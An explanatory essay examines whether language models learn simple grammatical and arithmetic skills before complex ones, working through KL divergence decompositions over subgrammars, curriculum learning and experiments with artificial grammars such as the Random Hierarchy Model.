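# Do language models learn simple parts before the whole, or everything at once?

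## What it means to learn parts in sequence or together

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters over many steps so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text become more probable. The network acquires skills such as grammar and arithmetic through these adjustments, without anyone programming in the rules. It might master simple skills before it makes any progress on the skills built from them, or it might make progress on all of them from the first steps.

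Published experiments seem to disagree. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that even the grammatical skills the models learned last were improving from the start. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) report a similar result for tiny models that learn artificial grammars. But in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models most often reach a passing accuracy on simpler operations before they reach it on tasks that combine those operations. A good part of this disagreement arises because the groups measured different things.

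### Loss and accuracy

Training minimises a single number, the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the actual next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 at that position, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

The loss cannot reach zero on ordinary text, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that after some phrase "tea" and "coffee" each follow half the time. A model that gives 0.5 to both has an average loss of 0.693 there, and no model can do better. A model that gives 0.8 to "tea" and 0.2 to "coffee" averages 0.916. The excess, 0.223, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one. Writing P for the true distribution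 and Q for the model's,

loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q), where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) and KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The entropy H(P) is the unpredictability of the text. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the true distribution exactly. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) call the entropy the irreducible loss and the KL term the reducible loss. They also reported that they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language from the largest language models of the time. For ordinary text, researchers can measure the sum of the two terms but have trouble separating them. They can calculate the KL divergence for text from an artificial source with known probabilities, which is one reason to use the grammars described below.

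An average over all tokens gives little idea of which skills a model has, so researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and test each one on specific tasks. Evanson and colleagues used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Liu and colleagues had the model produce an answer and required an exact match. In one of their tasks, the model must turn "run" into "RUNNING", and "running" scores zero. Accuracy plotted against training steps is the model's learning curve for that task.

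### Where the expectation of a curriculum comes from

Most people would probably guess that models learn simple skills first, as children seem to. *Growing trees* (Friedmann, Belletti and Rizzi, 2021) describes three stages of syntax in Hebrew-speaking children. They first learn simple sentences with a subject and a verb, then most questions and adverbs at the start of a sentence, and finally relative clauses ("the boy that I saw"), other embedded clauses and "why" questions. *Stages rather than ages in the acquisition of movement structures* (Friedmann and Reznick, 2021) also reports a set order among 60 children, aged from about two to nearly four, who each repeated 80 sentences.

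These studies establish an order in which children start producing the structures, but they are much weaker evidence about when children start learning them. In the speech samples that Evanson and colleagues reused in their comparison, a structure counted as learned if the child used it in the recording, but a child may well make progress on relative clauses for months before using one. Schulz and colleagues contrast their models, which learn all parts together, with children, who master the simple ones first, but the child data probably don't support so sharp a contrast.

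The other precedent is school, where teachers cover addition before algebra. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) turned this practice into a formal training method. It defines a curriculum as a series of training distributions in which easy examples have most of the weight at first, no example ever loses weight, and the variety of the data grows until the model is training on the full set. One test used five-word windows of text from Wikipedia. On the first pass, the network trained only on windows made up entirely of the 5,000 most frequent words, and each later pass added 5,000 more words, up to 20,000. The score was the average logarithm of the rank the network gave the correct last word of a window, so lower was better. The curriculum scored 2.78 and ordinary training 2.83, a statistically significant but small difference. If the logarithms are natural, the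 typical rank was about 16 instead of 17.

Bengio and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Jeffrey Elman, who argued in 1993 that a network could learn a small grammar by "starting small". They note that Rohde and Plaut seriously questioned his conclusion in 1999. Later results were mixed, and *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) mentions several works in which the best order was from hard to easy.

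Curriculum learning in this sense concerns the order in which a teacher supplies the data. A model could benefit from that ordering but not learn in the same order when trained on unsorted data, or the reverse. Most experiments on whether models learn parts before the whole leave the data unsorted and look for an order in what the model learns, which Liu and colleagues call an implicit curriculum.

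### The same order of mastery from different starts

Evanson and colleagues call learning sequential if a complex skill does not start to improve until the model has mastered the simpler ones. They call it parallel if all skills improve from the start, possibly at different speeds. The null hypothesis, which they contrast with both, is that the order varies from one model to the next.

An invented example shows why the two are easy to confuse. In it, two models learn three tasks, of which A is the simplest and C the most complex. The table shows their accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

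| Training step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential model, task A | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sequential model, task B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sequential model, task C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Parallel model, task A | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parallel model, task B | 50 | 58 | 67 | 75 | 83 | 92 | 100 |
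| Parallel model, task C | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |

If the pass mark is 75%, both models pass A at step 1,000, B at step 3,000 and C at step 5,000. A researcher who recorded only those steps could not tell the models apart, even though one made no progress on C for the first 4,000 steps and the other improved on C throughout. Evanson and colleagues make the same point with a diagram at the start of their paper.

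The onset of a skill is the point in training when performance on it starts to improve. Its emergence time is the first checkpoint at which performance passes a chosen level. In the table, the two models have the same emergence times but different onsets. The sequential model starts improving on the three tasks at steps 0, 2,000 and 4,000, while the parallel model starts improving on all three at step 0.

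Emergence times also depend on the pass mark. With a mark of 55%, the parallel model passes all three tasks at step 1,000, while the sequential model's times don't change. A low mark would therefore have revealed the difference between the models, but accuracy on a real test set fluctuates, and some random fluctuations will exceed a mark just above chance.

Onset is the harder of the two to observe because it requires checkpoints from very early in training. Evanson and colleagues tested their models every 100 steps and checked whether accuracy rose over the first three checkpoints. Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints per model, spread over as much as the first trillion tokens of training. That spacing was reasonable for their goal of ranking emergence times, but it is too coarse to show what happened in the first few hundred steps.

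The definitions also don't cover intermediate cases. If C starts to improve when A is half learned, learning is neither strictly sequential nor strictly parallel, and there is no obvious reason this wouldn't happen in real models.

### Grammars with known parts

In English it is hard to say what the parts are, let alone to control how often each one occurs. An artificial grammar settles both. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols until only words remain, and a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) attaches a probability to each rule, so that the options for any one symbol add up to 1. Here is a small one, made up for illustration:

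```
S  → NP VP                [1.0]
NP → the N                [0.8]
NP → the N that NP saw    [0.2]
N  → dog [0.5]  |  cat [0.5]
VP → slept [0.6]  |  ran [0.4]
```

The grammar generates a sentence by rewriting S until only words remain. S becomes "NP VP", and the rarer NP rule turns this into "the N that NP saw VP". Choosing "dog" for the first N, the common NP rule with "cat" as its noun for the inner NP, and "slept" for VP gives "the dog that the cat saw slept". The sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of these choices, 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024. Because NP occurs inside one of its own rules, noun phrases can nest to any depth.

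Schulz and colleagues define two kinds of subgrammar, meaning a part of such a grammar that is itself a grammar. An inner subgrammar is a building block of the full language. It starts from a symbol below the start symbol S and keeps every rule needed to expand it. Starting from NP, for example, gives a subgrammar that generates "the cat" and "the dog that the cat saw", which need a verb phrase to become sentences. An outer subgrammar is a simpler version of the full language, closer to the speech of a small child. It keeps S but drops some of the rules. Deleting the rule with "that" and raising the probability of the other NP rule to 1.0 leaves four complete sentences, including "the dog slept" and "the cat ran".

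Because the grammar's true probabilities are known, researchers can calculate how much missing one part adds to a model's KL divergence. After the opening words "the dog", the grammar continues with "that" 20% of the time, "slept" 48% and "ran" 32%. Suppose a model has nearly overlooked relative clauses, so it gives "that" a probability of 0.02 and divides the rest correctly between the two verbs. Its KL divergence at that point is about 0.30, all of it due to the neglected rule. The divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for "that" approaches zero, so training pushes the model from the start to allow for every common structure. This doesn't show that models learn the parts in parallel, since a model can get the frequency of "that" right without being able to finish the clause. Schulz and colleagues also prove that the divergence for the whole language is a sum of contributions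 from its subgrammars, so researchers can follow each part separately during training.

### Three claims that are often run together

Someone who says that a model learns the simple parts first may mean any of the following:

- The model masters simple skills before complex ones.
- Complex skills do not begin to improve until the model has mastered the simple ones.
- Complex skills depend causally on simple ones, so that training on a simple skill changes how fast the model learns a complex one.

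Emergence times are enough to test whether a model masters the parts before the whole. Testing whether it starts learning the whole only after mastering the parts requires onsets. A late start implies this order of mastery, but the parallel model in the table shows that the same order can occur without a late start.

Learning curves alone cannot establish that learning one part causally depends on learning another. In the toy grammar, only one noun phrase in five contains a relative clause, so a model might master relative clauses late just because it sees fewer of them. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own results, where either frequency or complexity could explain the learning order. A skill that depends on a component can also start to improve before the component is fully learned, since a half-learned component may already help. When Liu and colleagues call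 one task a prerequisite of another, they mean that they built the second out of the first, and they explicitly do not claim that the model computes it that way.

Testing whether one skill depends on another requires changing the training data. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) counts one skill as a prerequisite of another if a model trained on an equal mix of the two learns the second with no more total data than a model trained on the second alone. By that test, the prerequisites are not always the ones a teacher would expect. In three-digit addition, the ones digit of the answer can be worked out without looking at the tens. Yet a model trained on an equal mix of ones-digit and tens-digit questions reached the target loss on the ones digit in 32% fewer steps than a model trained on the ones digit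 alone.

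## Grammars with known parts: losses that fall together

When Schulz and colleagues trained tiny transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on text from probabilistic context-free grammars (PCFGs) they had designed, the error on all parts of each grammar fell together. They had conjectured that language models, like children, would learn simpler language first, as Mitropolsky (2025) recalls in *Towards a Learning Theory of Grammars*, a lecture about the project. They then asked whether the form of the loss could explain the result, and proved that the KL divergence is a sum with one term for each part. Cagnetta and Wyart had already related what transformers learn from such text to the levels of the grammar behind it, but Schulz and colleagues could follow each part's share of the error through training. Their paper appeared in October 2025, and they presented it at ICML,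 a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

The idea behind the sum is correct, though the printed formulas have a few small errors. The idea explains less about the parallel learning than it might seem to.

### Why the divergence is a sum

The sum runs over a grammar's top-level subgrammars, the largest proper parts into which it splits. Mitropolsky's example is a small programming language whose main rule is "if COND then DO else DO". COND stands for a condition and expands only into conditions, so it starts a proper subgrammar. DO stands for an action, which can be another if-statement, so the subgrammar that starts at DO is the whole language. Schulz and colleagues prove that every grammar splits into a hierarchy of subgrammars in exactly one way.

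In the simplest case, the start symbol S always becomes A followed by B. The grammar picks a string a from A and, independently, a string b from B, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(ab) = P_A(a) × P_B(b).

A language model writes from left to right, so its probability for the same string is also a product, by the chain rule of probability:

Q(ab) = Q(a) × Q(b | a),

where Q(b | a) is the probability that the model gives to b after it has seen a. Taking logarithms turns both products into sums:

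log [P(ab)/Q(ab)] = log [P_A(a)/Q(a)] + log [P_B(b)/Q(b | a)].

The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over strings from the grammar. Averaging the right-hand side as well gives

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P_A‖Q) + Σₐ P_A(a) × KL(P_B‖Q(· | a)).

The term for A is the model's error on A. The term for B is its error on B, averaged over everything A might have produced before it. The same argument works for longer sequences of parts and for the smaller parts within each part. This is the core of the paper's Theorem 4.3, which also has terms for any fixed words that S puts between the parts.

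For a worked example, let A be "red" or "blue", each half the time, and let B be "car" 90% of the time and "van" 10%. Suppose a model gives "red" and "blue" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and then gives "car" and "van" 0.6 and 0.4 whatever the colour. Its divergence on the colour is 0.223 nats, as in the tea and coffee example (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). On the vehicle it is

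0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226 nats.

The sum is 0.449. The divergence over the four complete strings is the same:

| String | True probability P | Model's probability Q | P log(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car | 0.45 | 0.48 | −0.029 |
| red van | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.093 |
| blue car | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.595 |
| blue van | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.024 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.449 |

A real model may predict a part differently in different contexts. Suppose the model above still gives "car" 0.6 after "red" but has learned the correct 0.9 after "blue". Its term for the vehicle is then the average of 0.226 and zero, or 0.113. Averaging the model's two predictions first, to 0.75 for "car" and 0.25 for "van", would give a divergence of only 0.072. The general theorem therefore needs to average each part's divergence over contexts rather than use a single divergence for each part.

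Corollary 4.5 covers models without this complication. Schulz and colleagues call a model context-insensitive if it gives a part the same distribution wherever that part can occur. The divergence then simplifies to

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ × KL(P_Aᵢ‖Q(Aᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the probability that part Aᵢ occurs. A part that turns up in one string out of ten counts for a tenth of its own divergence. Context-insensitivity is a strong assumption, as Schulz and colleagues say themselves. But they got similar curves when they varied the text in front of a subgrammar, so their small models probably come close to it on ordinary strings.

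### Two things the printed formula leaves out

If S has several rules, the model also has to predict which one the grammar will use. Suppose S becomes A or B with equal probability, where A is always "red" and B is always "blue". A model that gives "red" 0.8 and "blue" 0.2 has a divergence of 0.223, all of it from the choice between the rules, because each part has only one possible output. The published proof of Theorem 4.3 omits this choice. For a context-insensitive model, the complete formula adds the KL divergence between the true rule probabilities and the model's to Corollary 4.5. This extra term is zero when S has only one rule, as in the grammar behind the paper's main plot, so the corollary holds as printed in that case.

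Schulz and colleagues do keep the corresponding term in their theorem for outer subgrammars, which are simpler versions of the full language. The divergence then has three components: the error among the simple strings, the error among the remaining strings, and the error in the balance between the two groups. The first two are weighted by how common each group is. In the previous section, the model that gave relative clauses far too little probability had a divergence of 0.30, all of it from the error in balance.

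The other omission concerns where a part ends. Suppose A is "x" or "xx", each half the time, and B is always "y". A perfect model gives "x" a probability of 1 as the first token, then gives "x" and "y" a probability of 0.5 each as the second. Taking the model's probability to be 1 for the A-string "x" and 0.5 for "xx" makes A's term −0.35 and B's +0.35. The total is zero, as it should be for a perfect model, but a divergence is never negative, so these two terms are not really divergences of A and B.

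An end marker that counts as part of A solves the problem, because the model then has to predict where A stops before it moves on to B. Most of the grammars in the experiments have such markers.

### Grammars that contain themselves

Many grammars let the start symbol appear in its own rules. Let R be the number of times S appears on the right-hand side of the rule that the grammar picks for S, and let E[R] be its average. Each new S brings in a complete copy of the grammar, with a complete copy of its divergence. Writing D for the divergence of the whole grammar and Dᵢ for that of part i, Corollary 4.5 gives

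D = Σ pᵢDᵢ + E[R] × D, and therefore D = Σ pᵢDᵢ / (1 − E[R]).

This is Theorem 4.6, except that the paper omits the weights pᵢ from both the statement and the proof. The omission is a mistake, because with no recursion E[R] is zero and the theorem should reduce to Corollary 4.5. For two parts that each occur half the time, with divergences of 0.2 and 0.4, the corollary gives 0.3 but the printed theorem gives 0.6. Restoring the weights doesn't change the dependence on recursion, which is the purpose of the theorem.

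The paper illustrates the theorem with a language that has two rules. S becomes "x" with probability p, and "(S and S)" with probability 1 − p. Each S produces 2(1 − p) new S symbols on average, so the divergence is C/(2p − 1) for some constant C. If C = 1, the divergence is 1.25 at p = 0.9, 5 at p = 0.6 and 10 at p = 0.55. The formula does not apply at p = 0.5, because the average string is infinitely long. Schulz and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on versions of this language with different values of p, and its divergence rose steeply as p approached 0.5, as the formula predicts.

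Once a context-insensitive model has learned the fixed words, it can only be wrong about whether the next S will be an "x" or a bracket. The constant C is its error on that decision (the rule-choice term that the proof of Theorem 4.3 leaves out), and the decision comes up 1/(2p − 1) times in an average string. The divergence per string therefore grows as p falls because the strings get longer. But training normally averages over tokens. An average string has (3 − 2p)/(2p − 1) tokens, not counting the end-of-string token, which makes the divergence per token C/(3 − 2p). This falls from 0.83C at p = 0.9 to 0.53C at p = 0.55, so the theorem does not show that recursion is harder to learn.

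### What happened in training

The models had one to four layers and represented each token as a vector of 6 to 32 numbers. These dimensions imply roughly 1,500 to 16,000 parameters, compared with more than 100 million in the smallest GPT-2. Schulz and colleagues trained the models with AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, on batches of eight strings.

Their main plot is for a grammar with three sibling subgrammars, each occurring exactly once in every string. In the three-part grammar the paper gives for this purpose, one part produces some number of a's, then a "c", then the same number of b's. Another produces simple arithmetic, such as "2+3". The third produces a run of x's, which continues with probability 0.8 after each "x". Fixed markers show where each part begins and ends. The plot has curves for each part, the markers, and the total, which equals the sum of the others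 at every stage of training. The curves for the parts all fall together.

This comparison is reasonably fair because all the parts are equally frequent and, by the printed probabilities, have similar average lengths of about three to five tokens. To predict the run of x's perfectly, a model only has to give another "x" the right probability each time, whereas to predict the b's it has to keep track of the number of a's. If the models had learned in strict sequence, the divergence for the a's and b's should have stayed flat until the models had learned the x's, but Schulz and colleagues saw no such delay.

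Another plot covers nested subgrammars, where each level of the grammar contains the next, four levels deep. The curves again fall together, but this is weaker evidence. The divergence of an outer level includes the divergence of everything inside it, so progress on the innermost level lowers the outer curves too, unless the model gets worse at the outer levels' own rules. To see when the model began to learn those rules, one would have to subtract the inner divergence from the outer. (The printed grammar for this case also lets the top level double itself, so that a string with three units in a row has two derivations. Schulz and colleagues describe all their grammars as unambiguous, and the formulas assume that they are.)

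They report the same pattern for an outer subgrammar. One of the printed grammars produces English-like sentences such as "the lazy dog sleeps happily". Its simple version has bare nouns, no adverbs and no object, as in "dog sleeps". If the printed probabilities are right, only about 2% of the sentences in the full language are that simple (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.021). Small children presumably hear a much larger share of simple sentences, so this setup does less than a child's experience to favor learning them first.

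One reason to be careful with these results is that some of the early fall in loss may have little to do with grammar. Most of the model configurations have a vocabulary of 100 tokens, but the three-part grammar uses only about 20. The loss of a 100-token model would drop from about 4.6 nats per token to about 3.0, in every part at once, if the model learned only which 20 tokens are in use and none of the grammar's rules. The later stretch of the curves is therefore better evidence about rules than the beginning.

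The markers may also affect the timing. Schulz and colleagues don't test this, but an explicit sign at the start of each part may make it easier for a model to keep the parts separate and improve on all of them at once. English has few signs as clear as that. Training on the same grammars without markers would show how much they contribute, though the researchers would then have to decide how to assign the end of each part.

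### Why the sum does not explain the timing

Mitropolsky also describes a conjecture that models might learn subgrammars in parallel because the loss has this additive form. The theorem alone can't support this, because it holds for any model at any checkpoint, including a model that learns subgrammars in strict sequence. In the example with the coloured vehicles, one training run might remove all the error on the colour before reducing the error on the vehicle, while another might halve both errors. Both runs would reach a total divergence of about 0.225, and in both the separate errors would add up exactly to the total.

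Schulz and colleagues accept this. They write that the decomposition shows only that nothing in the task prevents parallel learning, and that one can construct artificial cases in which a model learns the subgrammars in sequence. They attribute the parallel learning to the architecture and the training method. In Corollary 4.7, they state informally that parallel learning must occur if a training step that improves the model on one part never makes it worse on any other part.

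A short calculation shows what this condition does. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is a sum, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the parts, g_A + g_B. For a small step size η, the loss on part B changes by approximately

−η (g_B · g_B + g_A · g_B),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The product g_B · g_B comes from learning B itself and is never negative, so it can only help. The product g_A · g_B is the side effect of learning A. If it is zero or positive, the loss on B cannot rise, and it falls whenever g_B is not zero.

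Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_A = (2, 0) and g_B = (−1, 0.5). Then g_B · g_B is 1.25 and g_A · g_B is −2, so the loss on B rises by 0.75η while the model learns A. This is the interference that the condition rules out. If instead g_B = (0, 0.1), the parts don't interfere and both losses fall, but A's falls by 4η and B's by only 0.01η, which is 400 times slower. That still counts as parallel learning, but on a plot, the model would seem to learn B only after A.

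Even where the condition holds, the corollary guarantees only that all the losses fall, not that they fall at similar speeds. It also assumes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't strictly cover the experiments it is meant to explain, which use AdamW. AdamW rescales the step for each parameter according to the recent size of its gradients, so the step for the whole loss is no longer the sum of the steps for the parts.

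Schulz and colleagues believe that their models meet the condition, because even a tiny transformer probably has more parameters than these grammars require, but they haven't tested this. In one experiment in Mitropolsky's lecture, a model trained on subgrammar A alone and then on subgrammar B alone forgot A, which seems to be evidence against their view. However, a model that went from one subgrammar to the full grammar kept what it had learned.

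This probably isn't a serious problem for the corollary, since the condition only has to hold along the path that ordinary training takes. There, every batch contains both parts, and nothing pushes the model to unlearn A. One could test this directly by computing the gradient for each part at a series of checkpoints and checking the sign of their products, which would take little compute with models this small. According to the lecture, the empirical findings have no theoretical basis so far, apart from the additivity of the loss.

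### Parts that lag or stall

Other work with known sources suggests that losses on different parts can fall at different speeds, and that some may not fall at all. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) trained language models on text from a known PCFG and found striking differences in learning dynamics between classes of words.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. They used probabilistic finite automata, which are simpler than context-free grammars. An automaton moves between a fixed set of states and usually emits a symbol with each move. They too split the KL divergence into components, here one for each state. One of their automata produces either a run of a's or a string with an odd number of b's. Theory suggests that transformers learn the run of a's easily but have trouble with parity (whether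 a number is odd or even).

The results matched the theory. As the number of parity examples in the training data grew, the transformer's divergence on the odd state levelled off. The divergence of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, dropped to about a tenth of the transformer's. These curves plot divergence against the number of examples, not training time, so they don't show the order in which a single model learned things. They do show that a model can make little further progress on one part of a divergence even when the divergence splits neatly into parts.

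They mainly wanted to separate difficulty from frequency. Making parity strings rarer by changing the automaton's probabilities also changes the average length of the strings, so a poor score on parity could come from either the rarity or the change in length. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues developed a way to sample training sets in which a chosen transition occurs an exact number of times, without changing the automaton's probabilities. In one set of experiments, on many automata with dozens of states, the relation between frequency and performance reversed when they controlled the count this way. The same confusion could affect any comparison of subgrammars that occur at different rates. This is largely not a problem for Schulz and colleagues' main plot, because its three parts each occur once in every string.

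### Low loss and deep nesting

The sum does impose one kind of order. If the terms are true divergences, none of them is negative, so the total is at least as large as any one of them and cannot reach zero before they do. A similar rule holds for any fixed threshold. If a model passes once its divergence is below 0.1, then by the time it passes on whole strings, it must have passed on every part that occurs in all of them. So if a model's loss falls below some level on the parts before it does on the whole, that is not evidence of a curriculum.

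Rare parts are an exception, because the total weights each part by how often it occurs. A part that appears in 1% of strings can have a divergence of 2 nats and add only 0.02 nats to the total, so the total can be close to zero while the model still predicts that part badly.

Schulz and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a grammar of nested brackets. The grammar produces a series of groups such as "(a)" and "(((a)))". Inside a group, it opens another bracket with probability 0.8 and writes "a" with probability 0.2, at any depth. A small transformer reached a very low average loss on this language. The researchers then tested it on unusually long contexts, some flat, with many copies of "(a)" in a row, and others deeply nested. They designed the contexts so that the correct next-token prediction was the same in all of them.

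The model's error stayed low on the flat contexts however long they became, but on the nested ones it grew with depth, reaching about 0.16 to 0.17 at a depth of 200. Whether a flat, nested or ungrammatical sequence came before the nested brackets made almost no difference. The depth of the unfinished part seems to cause the error. The correct prediction never changed, so the model didn't have to count the brackets to get it right.

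Deep nesting is rare in the training data. Under the printed probabilities, the chance that a group is at least 50 brackets deep is 0.8⁴⁹, or about 1 in 56,000, and for 200 brackets it is about 5 in 10²⁰. The model's behavior at such depths therefore barely affects the average loss. But rarity can't fully explain why the model failed to extend what it had learned to deep groups, because it did extend it to long runs of flat groups, which are rarer still. Each "(a)" requires the grammar to write "a" at the first opportunity, which it does only 20% of the time, so even ten in a row have a probability below one in ten million.

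An informal test on a much larger model gave a similar result. Schulz and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 Instant, an OpenAI chat model, two types of arithmetic problem: a sum of 50 short expressions, and a single expression with brackets nested seven deep. It solved all five of the long sums but only two of the five deep expressions. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which works through a problem before answering, solved all of them in three to four minutes each. With only five problems of each type, the test is purely anecdotal, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge.

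Transformers can learn complicated nested grammars. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) reports that GPT-type models do well on context-free grammars whose sentences run to hundreds of tokens and are ambiguous when one looks at only a short stretch. A model can handle the structures that its grammar usually produces and still fail on much deeper ones, so the two findings are compatible. Schulz and colleagues suspect that even a two-layer transformer could represent the bracket language correctly to a very great depth, but that gradient descent doesn't find the right parameters. They leave open the possibility that such small networks can't represent it.

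## Grammars learned level by level as data grows

In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) also trained transformers on text from artificial grammars. They found that the models learned in stages, whereas Schulz and colleagues found losses that fall together. With little training data, the models used only the token just before the one they had to predict. With more data, they also used distant tokens and the deeper structure that links them. Distant tokens are more weakly related, so detecting the relation takes more examples. The two findings concern different things, so both are probably right.

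### A grammar shaped like a fixed tree

The grammars come from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of PCFGs simple enough for exact calculations. Every string starts as a single symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with s symbols from the next level down, further rules replace each of those, and after L rounds the symbols are the tokens of the string. Each level has its own set of v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely rules. The researchers draw the rules at random once and then keep them fixed. No two symbols can produce the same sequence, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the hidden symbols above them.

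The main example has L = 3, s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, so its strings have eight tokens. The grammar can produce about 67 million strings (32 × 8⁷). It has no recursion, because a symbol can only produce symbols one level below it. The model's task is to predict token 8 from the seven before it. Token 7 has the same parent as token 8. Tokens 5 and 6 share another parent but have the same grandparent as token 8, and tokens 1 to 4 are connected to it only through the root.

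### Weaker correlations at longer range

Only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs can occur as tokens 7 and 8 (32 parents with eight rules each), and each turns up in about one string in 256. If the two tokens were independent, each of the 1,024 pairs would turn up in about one string in 1,024. The correlation between two tokens is the typical gap between how often pairs occur and how often they would occur by chance. For tokens 7 and 8 it is about 0.0017, which is larger than the chance frequency of 1/1,024.

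For more distant tokens the gap is smaller, because more random choices lie between them. If ℓ is the level of the closest common ancestor, counted upwards from the tokens, the correlation is approximately

C_ℓ = √[(1 − m/v^(s−1)) / (v³ m^(2ℓ−1))].

Each further level divides the correlation by m = 8. Tokens 5 and 6 each have a correlation of about 0.00021 with token 8, so a typical pair occurs about 22% more often or less often than chance. For tokens 1 to 4, the difference is 2.7%.

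A learner has to estimate these frequencies from a limited number of strings. With P strings, random variation adds an error of about 1/(v√P) to each estimate. For 10,000 strings the error is 0.00031, which is larger than the correlation with tokens 5 and 6. A model trained on them can learn how token 7 affects token 8, but little about the effect of earlier tokens. For 100,000 strings the error is 0.0001, so tokens 5 and 6 become useful, while the correlations with tokens 1 to 4 are still smaller than the error. Cagnetta and Wyart describe this as an effective context window that grows with the training set. Training for longer on the same 10,000 strings wouldn't widen it, because the error comes from the data.

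### How correlations reveal the hidden symbols

The longer range also lets a learner infer deeper symbols. The parent of tokens 5 and 6 can produce eight different pairs, and once the parent is fixed, the choice of pair has no influence on token 8. All eight pairs therefore have the same correlation with token 8. A learner that can measure these correlations well enough can sort the 256 possible pairs into 32 groups, one for each hidden parent. It can then treat the parents as tokens and find the grandparents in the same way.

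Knowing the hidden symbols greatly reduces the data a learner needs. It can then predict token 8 from token 7, the parent of tokens 5 and 6, and the grandparent of tokens 1 to 4 as well as it could from all seven tokens. A learner that only counted what follows each seven-token context would need to see most of the 67 million strings.

A level comes within reach when its correlation exceeds the noise. Cagnetta and Wyart print the required number of strings as

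P_ℓ = (v² C_ℓ)⁻¹ = v m^(2ℓ−1) (1 − m/v^(s−1))⁻¹.

A misprint in the middle expression leaves C_ℓ unsquared. The right-hand side agrees with the paper's formulas for the correlation and the noise. In the example, 1 − m/v^(s−1) is 0.75, so the first level takes 32 × 8/0.75, or about 341 strings, and the second takes 32 × 8³/0.75, or about 21,800. Each further level multiplies the number by m², or 64.

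The paper also has a formula for how many values of token 8 the rules still allow, on average, once the model can use a given level. The logarithm of this number is an upper bound on the loss. For the example grammar, the two formulas give:

| Deepest level in use | Tokens the model can use | Training strings required | Possible values of token 8 | Upper bound on loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
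| None | None | 0 | 32 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 7 | 341 | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 5 to 7 | 21,800 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.54 |

Even the last level requires only about 2% of the possible strings. These numbers are rough thresholds, though, and Cagnetta and Wyart have experimental evidence but no proof that networks trained by gradient descent follow this strategy.

### Steps in the test loss

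They trained three-layer transformers on this grammar and on a similar one with m = 11, and averaged the results over eight random grammars and starting points. The test loss fell in steps, near the predicted training-set sizes and roughly to the predicted levels. When they let the model see only the last few tokens, the loss followed the same curve at first and then levelled off. The later drops therefore came from using more of the context, not from making better use of the nearest tokens.

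The horizontal axis of these plots is training set size. Each point is a separate model, trained until it closely fitted its own training set. The steps show how much a model can learn from a given amount of data, but not the order in which a single model learns. These plots don't rule out that a model trained on 1.4 million strings makes progress on all three levels at once.

In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) tracked loss over training time instead. They gave a four-layer transformer 128 new strings at every step, and its loss again fell in stages. Time and data grow together in this design, so it can't separate their effects, but it does follow a single model. The researchers also changed a hidden symbol in the tree behind a string, along with the tokens below it, and checked whether the model's last layer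 reacted. Around the first drop in loss, the layer reacted only to changes in the token just before the missing one. It then became sensitive to deeper symbols one level at a time, in order of depth. At each stage, it eventually stopped reacting when the researchers replaced the tokens under a symbol but kept the symbol, which suggests it had learned to encode the symbol.

If using each level counts as a separate skill, this is close to sequential learning as Evanson and colleagues use the term, since the model starts learning the deeper skills later. Weaker correlations at the deeper levels could alone produce this order, even if learning those levels doesn't require learning the shallower ones first.

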